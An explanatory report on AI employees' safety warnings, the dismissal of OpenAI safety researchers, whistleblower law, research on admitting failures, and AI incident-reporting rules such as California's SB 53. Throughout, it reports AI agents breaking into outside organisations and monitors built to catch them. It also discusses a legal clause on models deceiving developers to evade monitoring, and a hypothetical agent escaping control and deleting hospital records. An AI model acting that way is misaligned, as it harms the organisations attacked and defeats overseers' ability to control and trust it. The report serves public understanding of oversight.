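Reuters, which broke the Q* story, relied on two people and had not seen the letter. The Verge soon cited a source who said the board had never received one. A law firm that investigated the board's brief removal of Sam Altman that month later concluded that safety concerns had not caused it. Yet the technical part of the story held up. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. That September, the company released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Readers who dismissed the story because of its thin sourcing would have missed a real advance, although the system reported as a possible threat to humanity could then solve only school-level mathematics problems.

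The "right to warn" signatories made a claim that could be checked against documents. A few weeks earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI admitted the terms existed and released former employees from them.

Later events best support the emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that the two warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Reporters read the messages, so this account does not depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI said that it took such concerns seriously and needed to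 move faster on security. In October it reported that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the break-in at Hugging Face, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness, although the people who built the monitors already knew what they had to catch.

But the emails became news because the break-in happened. Nobody has counted the internal warnings at OpenAI that were not followed by an incident. If staff sent 40 warnings in a year and one preceded a disaster, that one would look prophetic even though the other 39 were wrong. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the case goes far enough, the state can demand the company's internal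 messages, and a court may learn more about these warnings.

Coxon's warning contained several claims that need different evidence. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces most of the thread he posted on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a claim his colleagues could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed it the same night. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research leader, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). This partly answers the objection that Coxon, who was 27 and about two months into his job at Anthropic, was too junior to know.

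Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private. Outsiders cannot check this unless somebody publishes the private remarks. He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". This prediction can be checked at the end of 2027, but only loosely, because he said "could".

News outlets can contradict each other even about a public statement. KSL reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at under 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that he put it at more than 10 per cent. Both report that he considered current models a low risk.

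Coxon's thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, and Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, responded the next day. Insider warnings in February had hardly registered in Congress or the White House, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The September warnings were not much more specific, but in the meantime OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models broke into other organisations. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on Hugging Face had shocked him, and he resigned days after reading it. The companies' disclosures therefore prompted his warning and probably also made people more willing to believe it.

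### Advertising, self-interest and subculture

Sceptics argue that warnings about AI's power advertise the product. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes a fortnight in which both companies published papers about the dangers of frontier AI, released their most powerful models yet, offered free developer tools and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

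The argument that warnings are marketing works better against companies than against their staff. A marketing department may want customers to hear that a model is powerful, but it gains little when they hear that nobody can control it. On the morning of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time in premarket trading, though the report may not have been the cause. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. His denial proves nothing, because a marketer would also deny it, but leaving his job is harder to explain as marketing. Still, even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement, which may be one reason companies tolerate warnings they would not issue themselves.

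Others suspect that the warnings build support for rules that suit large companies. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of scaring people to capture its regulators. A compliance bill of $10 million is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent for one that sells $50 million, so a rule that both must follow can protect the larger one from competition.

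Employees often ask for things that would hurt the largest companies most, such as outside auditors in their offices or a halt to training. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as California did when it limited the strictest duties in its frontier AI law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The sceptics' argument still applies to Coxon's suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, because such a ban could preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

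A subtler doubt is that the people who warn belong to one subculture. Many safety researchers read the same forums and applied to AI companies because they already held strong views about AI risk. A hundred such people who agree may provide little more evidence than ten, because they did not form their views independently. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Even Marks's remark about seniority fits this, since senior staff have usually spent longest among people who share these worries.

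Shared beliefs can explain why someone expects a catastrophe, but not why a break-in happened at Hugging Face. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives described how the company was running its tests, and a person with no opinion about extinction could have made the same complaint. Someone who suspects that warnings reflect the beliefs of a subculture should therefore discount estimates of the chance of catastrophe much more than reports of what employees saw. The staff who are not worried are also a selected group, because people who thought the work too dangerous have left or never applied, and those who stayed earn a living from it. If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign the July letter. Some disagreed with it, while others may have been afraid to sign or never saw it.

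### Crying wolf

Listeners may stop paying attention after repeated warnings come to nothing. Sceptics often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing misuse, the company first published only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Such inattention can be dangerous. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

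A year without a catastrophe, however, is only weak evidence against a warning that one is possible. Suppose a listener thinks two things equally likely: that there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, as the warning claims, or that there is no danger at all. The listener's confidence in the warning should fall from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent after one year without a catastrophe, and to 48.7 per cent after five. Warnings of a higher, nearer risk lose credibility much faster. If the warning had been of a 50 per cent chance within three years, three years without a catastrophe would cut the listener's confidence to 33 per cent.

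The same arithmetic supports the sceptics' complaint that a cautious warning about a distant catastrophe is almost impossible to refute, and so neither improves nor damages the speaker's record. Employees who want to be believed in five years could also make predictions that others can check within one, such as how often a model will try to get round its monitors in a given test.

A listener also does not need to fully believe a warning to act on it. An inspection that costs $5 million and could prevent a $1 billion loss is worth doing if it has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing that loss. Halting all training costs far more, so it requires much stronger evidence.

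### What keeps staff quiet

Besides confidentiality agreements, some companies have used non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company even when it reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI's clause lasted for life and forbade former staff to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and later signed the "right to warn" letter, refused to accept the clause, although he expected to lose shares that he estimated were worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and dropped them.

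Owning shares can discourage employees from giving warnings even when no contract clause does. Anthropic is now a listed company, so an employee who holds its stock loses money if their warning lowers the share price.

Staff also need to know what will happen if they complain. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. An unpublished policy may be good, but outsiders cannot tell who investigates complaints about the chief executive or whether the policy protects people who go to a regulator.

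When employees are afraid to speak out, the public can infer little from their silence. Suppose 20 employees know of a serious fault, and each has a 5 per cent chance of speaking publicly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), so silence is somewhat reassuring. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 18 per cent, and silence offers almost no reassurance.

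### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He had also written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

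Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story, traces the dismissals to a 1 September press report that said Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source. Its security team suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

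OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter about the case. The leaders added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally kept employment matters private. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

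All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable to humans before sharing it with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

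Neither side disputes the phone searches, the Signal chats or the close work with outside safety groups. They disagree about what the messages contained and why OpenAI acted. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI may have found a real breach of its rules and also looked harder at people who had become troublesome. A later comment by OpenAI's spokeswoman contradicted the company's explanation to Wang, which counts against the company. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also erased records that might have cleared the researchers.

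The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. Thezvi also observes that OpenAI would have declared support for the three fired researchers' safety proposals whether or not it was sincere. Outsiders therefore cannot use that declaration to decide which account is true.

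Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, the dismissals have also weakened outside audits, because auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look. The three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic did something like this in October, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access". It told its employees to share information with METR staff except in listed categories, such as model design.

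### Which disclosures the law protects

Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. The "right to warn" signatories complained that many AI risks are not yet illegal, so an employee who reports one may have no protection. Legislators in California, the European Union and Washington have responded in different ways.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
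|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act |
| EU AI Act, through the EU's Whistleblower Directive, since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases |
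| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to a substantial and specific danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for warnings about danger, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The OpenAI wiki episode would have fallen far below that threshold. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An older California law protects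 any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities.

The three OpenAI researchers might find SB 53 hard to use. Its list of recipients does not include METR or Redwood Research, so sharing a document with Greenblatt probably falls outside the law. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, who could count as people with power to act. Even then, he would need reasonable cause to believe he was revealing a specific, catastrophic danger, and a proposal about the industry's future model designs may not meet that standard.

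The federal bill would protect more people, cover less serious dangers, and stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. But neither it nor SB 53 protects someone who speaks to a journalist, as Mills's sources did, or posts a warning on social media, as Coxon did. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels failed.

The European whistleblowing directive protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities and getting no adequate response, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public at once because they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. However, an employee who relies on the AI Act must be reporting a breach of it, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An engineer in Europe who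 went public about an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment might have to argue in court that the law covered the model.

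## Does admitting a failure raise or lower trust?

A company that admits a failure usually suffers less than one exposed by somebody else, but often more than one whose failure never comes out. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on students, from hospitals and from data breaches. Only some of it measures trust, while the rest measures lawsuits, lost customers or share prices, which can change for other reasons.

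### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of a woman applying for a job as a senior tax accountant. The recruiter tells her that, according to her references, she filed a return that understated a client's capital gains. In some versions she allegedly did not know the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In others she allegedly did it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologises, taking responsibility and promising it will not happen again, or denies it and blames office politics. The students played the hiring manager and rated her from 1 to 7.

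The recruiter in that experiment had no proof. In a second experiment, with 444 students, the state accountancy board then ruled her guilty or innocent. The table gives the average ratings without proof and after a guilty ruling.

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, no proof | Integrity, found guilty | Hiring, no proof | Hiring, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
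| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Cheated on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
| Cheated on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

Without proof, an apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but a denial worked better when the accusation was cheating. For cheating, perceived integrity was 1.66 points higher after a denial than after an apology. That is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Kim and colleagues explain that even capable accountants sometimes make mistakes, so people infer little about ability from one error. But people believe that only dishonest accountants cheat, so they take one admitted fraud as proof of dishonesty.

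Denying an honest mistake badly damaged the applicant's perceived integrity once she was proven guilty, because the lie was itself dishonest. Students who learned that she had lied about her ignorance rated her integrity at 2.62, almost the same score she got for admitting deliberate fraud (2.63).

Lying about fraud, by contrast, hardly lowered her integrity rating any further, though it did make the students less willing to hire her. Kim and colleagues worry that people therefore reward false denials. A rough calculation combining the two experiments suggests that a guilty applicant who cared only about getting the job would do better to deny the fraud unless the chance of later proof was above about 41 per cent.

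The tax return was equally wrong in every version, and only the description of the motive changed. A company therefore has good reason to call a failure an honest mistake, apologise for it, and deny anything that reflects badly on its motives. In July 2026 Anthropic called its agents' break-ins mostly an operational failure, and in September OpenAI acknowledged its lack of disclosure about the German wiki but denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Both companies may have been sincere, but a less honest company would have said much the same, and outsiders have little way to check a motive.

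A job interview with a stranger is very different from a press statement by a large company with a history. Fuoli et al. point out that advice on crisis communication has generally treated apology as the best way to restore a company's image, whereas the experiments that favour denial mostly concern trust between individuals.

### Telling the bad news first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own bad news before anyone else does. In experiments on this, researchers tell every participant about the failure and vary only who announces it.

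Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, gave 65 Dutch students a made-up newspaper article about a cholesterol drug that caused headaches. In one version the manufacturer revealed the side effect at a press conference, and in the other an outside agency discovered it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same manufacturer. Of those who read that the company had come forward, 59 per cent ordered it, compared with 13 per cent of the others. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be between about 26 and 66 percentage points.

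In two further experiments, Fennis and Stroebe varied the company's earlier reputation. Breaking the bad news itself, rather than leaving it to others, helped a company only if its reputation was poor. If this applies to AI companies, they have more to gain than most firms from disclosing their own failures, since polls show that most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

The effect is much smaller in larger samples. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, pooled six of their own experiments, including ones that had not worked well individually. The 1,573 Canadian and Spanish students read about a politician who had taken money from a banned donor or a doctor whose patient had suffered from poor care. They rated the offender as more trustworthy when he confessed than when someone else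 exposed him, but the correlation was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The correlation for credibility was 0.09.

In the experiments, confessions worked better when offenders also explained why they had come forward or how they had found the problem, but giving both explanations worked no better than giving one. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in September when it reported that it had found its fourth break-in while preparing files for an outside reviewer.

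The kind of failure also seems to matter, though the results conflict. In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, with 180 Dutch participants, a brand kept more of people's trust when it revealed its own moral failing than when someone else exposed it, but coming forward gave no advantage when a product had caused harm. With the headache drug, which was also a harmful product, coming forward helped a great deal.

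The result for moral failings also seems to contradict what Kim and colleagues found for integrity. But the job applicant's denial helped her by leaving open the possibility that she was innocent, whereas participants in the Dutch study learned of the brand's failing either way. In practice, whether admitting a failure helps a company depends on how likely the facts are to come out anyway.

Admitting a failure may also do little for trust among people who see the admission as a tactic. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder, or disclosing a problem before others do, worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. Many people who follow AI already suspect that companies' alarming announcements are advertisements, so they may give less credit for an admission than students who read about a fictitious drug maker.

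### When others have forced the admission

Once somebody else has published a company's failure, the company can no longer gain the benefit of disclosing it first. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode the day after outside researchers reported it. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that exposure by others does so much harm because people infer that the company was hiding the information, and then that the information must be serious, since the company would otherwise have had no reason to hide it.

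A voluntary admission earns more trust if the failure was unlikely to come out anyway. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found a confession more credible when a third party would probably not have discovered the offence. On that evidence, Anthropic should have earned more trust by reporting break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed than OpenAI did by saying its models were responsible for an attack that Hugging Face had announced five days earlier. Hugging Face still learned from OpenAI's admission whose agents had attacked it.

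Few experiments compare an admission with complete silence. Fennis and Stroebe describe one from 1992 in which a politician running for re-election revealed a scandal, a newspaper revealed it, or participants heard of no scandal. Confession brought liking and willingness to vote for him almost back to the level of the group that had heard nothing. The small remaining gap may give a company that believes its own secret is safe a reason to stay silent.

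### Hospitals that own up

Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about its medical errors and offered them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation* (2010) compares the health system's records from before and after the change, covering 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and average monthly liability costs fell by 59 per cent.

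The comparison cannot show that openness caused the improvement. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period. The hospital employed its own doctors, had its own insurance company and often accepted legal responsibility, which made prompt offers easier than in many other places.

Kachalia, Sands and colleagues used a stronger design in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, comparing trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with trends at comparable hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* reports on a related study in which 5 per cent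 of 989 harmful events at six Massachusetts hospitals led to claims or lawsuits. Openness did not bring the surge in lawsuits that many hospitals had feared, but the Massachusetts results are more modest than Michigan's.

Apologies without compensation have a worse record. Many American states have passed apology laws, which prevent a doctor's apology from being used as evidence in a malpractice case. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found that these laws did not help surgeons. For other doctors, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. One plausible reason is that these doctors' patients often don't know anything went wrong until they hear the apology.

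The same could happen to an AI company that tells an organisation about a break-in the organisation had missed. Services Australia, for example, learned from OpenAI's email that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. Fear of alerting a possible plaintiff gives companies a motive to keep quiet even when they would prefer to be open, and a sincere apology does not remove that motive.

None of these hospital studies measured trust directly. A patient who has accepted money has less reason to sue, whether or not she trusts the hospital. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a literature review, lists five studies of programmes that combine disclosure with resolution. Three found fewer claims, but only one reported an improvement in patient satisfaction, the review's closest measure to trust.

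### Customers and shareholders after a data breach

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of how Americans reacted when companies notified them that a breach had exposed their personal data. The survey covered 2,038 adults in May and June 2015, according to JD Supra's *RAND Corporation Issues Report*. About a quarter remembered receiving a notice in the previous year, and only 11 per cent of those said they had stopped dealing with the company.

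That 11 per cent is fewer than 60 people, who were describing their own behaviour from memory. It also counts only customers who left, and those who stay may trust a company less but find it inconvenient to leave. The survey had no comparison group of customers whose company had lost data and had not told them. Notices often came late, since 44 per cent of those who got one already knew of the breach. When asked what would highly satisfy them, 63 per cent of respondents chose immediate notification and 68 per cent chose steps to prevent a repeat. Respondents valued both above financial compensation.

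Share prices give a more objective measure, though of money rather than trust. A study summarised in Insurance Journal (2018) estimated that companies lost about 1 per cent of their market value on average after a disclosed cyberattack, and more when the hackers took personal financial information. Arcuri, Brogi and Gandolfi, in *How does cyber crime affect firms?*, also found substantial falls after announcements of attacks between 1995 and 2015.

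Secrecy seems to make the fall in a firm's share price after a cyber-attack worse. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that firms disclosed themselves with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent after disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when withheld attacks were discovered. Concealment does not explain the whole gap, because managers withheld the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price more in any case.

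Even with the full gap, silence might still be the better choice. If a manager expected to lose 0.7 per cent by disclosing and 3.6 per cent if outsiders found out, silence would have the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19 per cent (0.7/3.6). Disclosing a severe attack would lose more than 0.7 per cent, so silence would be attractive at even higher chances of discovery. Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40 per cent chance that an attack has happened. Much voluntary disclosure may therefore come from firms that expect the news to come out soon.

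### Quality labels and disclaimers on AI

Experiments on AI have tested other kinds of openness. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, January 2026) reported a simulated market in AI systems with 330 online participants. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake, and could delegate any of them to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

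Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw each system's test accuracy, which was partial disclosure because a third of the bad systems had also scored well. One group, facing nine bad systems, had full disclosure and could identify the good one with certainty.

Partial disclosure changed which systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they delegated. With three bad systems, participants who saw the accuracy labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than those who saw only names. With six bad systems the gain was about 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance.

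The high-accuracy labels were useful only while bad systems were rare, because bad systems could earn them too. When three systems are bad, eight carry the label and seven of those are good. When nine are bad, four carry the label and only one of those is good. A participant who picks one of those four at random gets the right answer about 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

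Full disclosure helped most, adding about three right answers in every ten. Even then, participants delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions to a system they could see was right nine times out of ten.

The labels in this market were always true, and nobody had to decide whether to believe the seller. They also described ordinary quality, whereas in an incident report the company responsible describes one event, often a rare and embarrassing one.

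Disclaimers on AI output are even less like incident reports. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, August 2026) reports an exploratory survey in which 52 people gave 378 ratings to short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

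That last measure is weak, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw it in bold. Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can raise trust because readers take them as a sign of honesty. This is plausible, but the survey is too small to establish it, and the evidence comes from open-ended answers, such as one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. A company also risks little by giving a standard warning that output "may be inaccurate", unlike when it admits a break-in.

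Neither Erlei and colleagues nor Todkar showed participants an AI company admitting an incident, so we cannot infer from their results how people react to such an admission. A direct test could randomly assign people to hear the same account of a break-in from the company, hear it from the victim, or hear nothing. If the effect were as small as the one Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found, each group would need about 230 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so an experiment the size of the headache-drug study would probably miss it.

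### More trust and better-placed trust

Most of these studies count a rise in trust as success, whereas the philosopher Onora O'Neill asks whether trust is well placed. Suppose one AI company's safety claims deserve 80 per cent confidence and another's deserve 40, and the public has 70 per cent confidence in both. If honest disclosure corrects both figures, average trust falls from 70 to 60. A poll would show that confidence in the industry had fallen, although people's beliefs about both companies had become accurate.

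By this standard, some of the results above look less encouraging. Students in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave an applicant who had lied about fraud almost the same integrity rating as one who had confessed to it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found that an offender could gain trust by explaining why he confessed, without telling people any more about the offence. A company could gain trust in the same way by writing at length about its commitment to candour while saying little about what its agents did.

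The AI market showed the opposite pattern. Reliance did not rise significantly, but participants made better choices about what to rely on. Erlei and colleagues could tell the choices were better because they had decided in advance which systems were good. Nobody outside an AI company knows how much trust it deserves, so a survey taken after a real admission can show whether trust rose or fell but not whether the change was warranted.

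Disclosure can also move trust in the wrong direction when only some companies disclose. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked 71 other students to rate the applicant before and after they heard the accusation. Her competence rating averaged 5.64 before the accusation, and 4.56 in the main experiment after she had apologised for an honest mistake. Her integrity rating averaged 5.32 both times. If companies are like applicants, one that admits its monitoring failed will look just as honest as before but less able than a rival that had the same failure and kept quiet.

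Published counts produce the same distortion. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. The first searches thoroughly, finds 15 and publishes them all. The second checks a small part of its records, finds two and publishes both. A customer who compares the totals will think the second developer is more than seven times safer. If the customer knows that the first search catches 75 per cent of incidents and the second 10 per cent, they can divide each total by its rate and get 20 for both. Companies rarely publish those rates, so customers usually have only the totals.

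## What must AI companies report, to whom and how fast?

In 2026 the law required AI companies to report only a few of their failures, and to officials rather than the public. California's SB 53 has applied since January. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The European Union's AI Act has two reporting rules. The rule for "high-risk" AI systems will have little practical effect before December 2027. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets its deadlines. In September 2026 OpenAI added a voluntary framework, the only one of these five schemes that sends reports to the public.

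| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires injury or a catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation | Only through anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
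| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not directly |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | Not directly |
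| EU code, safety chapter | A serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act | Not directly |
| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days; none for large investigations | The public | None | Yes |

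### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 places its reporting duty on frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as those who train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
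- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents only if someone is killed or injured. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft unless somebody died or was hurt as a result. If a model copied itself to a server abroad and injured nobody, the company would not have to report that as a loss of control.

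Most of the remaining cases depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". The Act uses the same threshold as for employees' warnings (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage). A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The Act also requires the model to be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

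Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, breaks into a hospital group's network and deletes the appointment records. Repairs cost $40 million and nobody is hurt. The developer probably has no duty to report the incident, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold and the loss of control injured nobody. If a patient had missed an urgent operation and been harmed as a result, the developer would have 15 days to report it.

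The Act doesn't make entirely clear when a catastrophic risk has materialised. The natural reading is that the harm must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion, but a broader reading would include smaller harm from an event that could easily have become a catastrophe. Counting incidents is also a problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count as one or many. If a group of agents did $100 million of damage at each of 12 companies, the developer could describe that as one incident costing $1.2 billion or as 12 that each fall below the threshold.

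Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred. Its exception for tests has a sensible purpose, since researchers often test whether a model will lie to them, and reporting every lie would overwhelm the office. But the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. It should not cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking skill. A company might reply that the exception still applies because a hacking test encourages a model to get round defences of every sort.

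A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act does not define "discovering", so a company could argue that it discovers an incident only when its lawyers conclude that the event qualifies as one. The office's reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Developers may amend their reports. Members of the public may also send reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

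The public cannot obtain the reports, because the Act exempts them from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, legislators, the federal government or state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. No report filed under SB 53 is publicly known, so that summary should be the first sign of whether companies have filed any. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened or that companies judged nothing serious enough to report.

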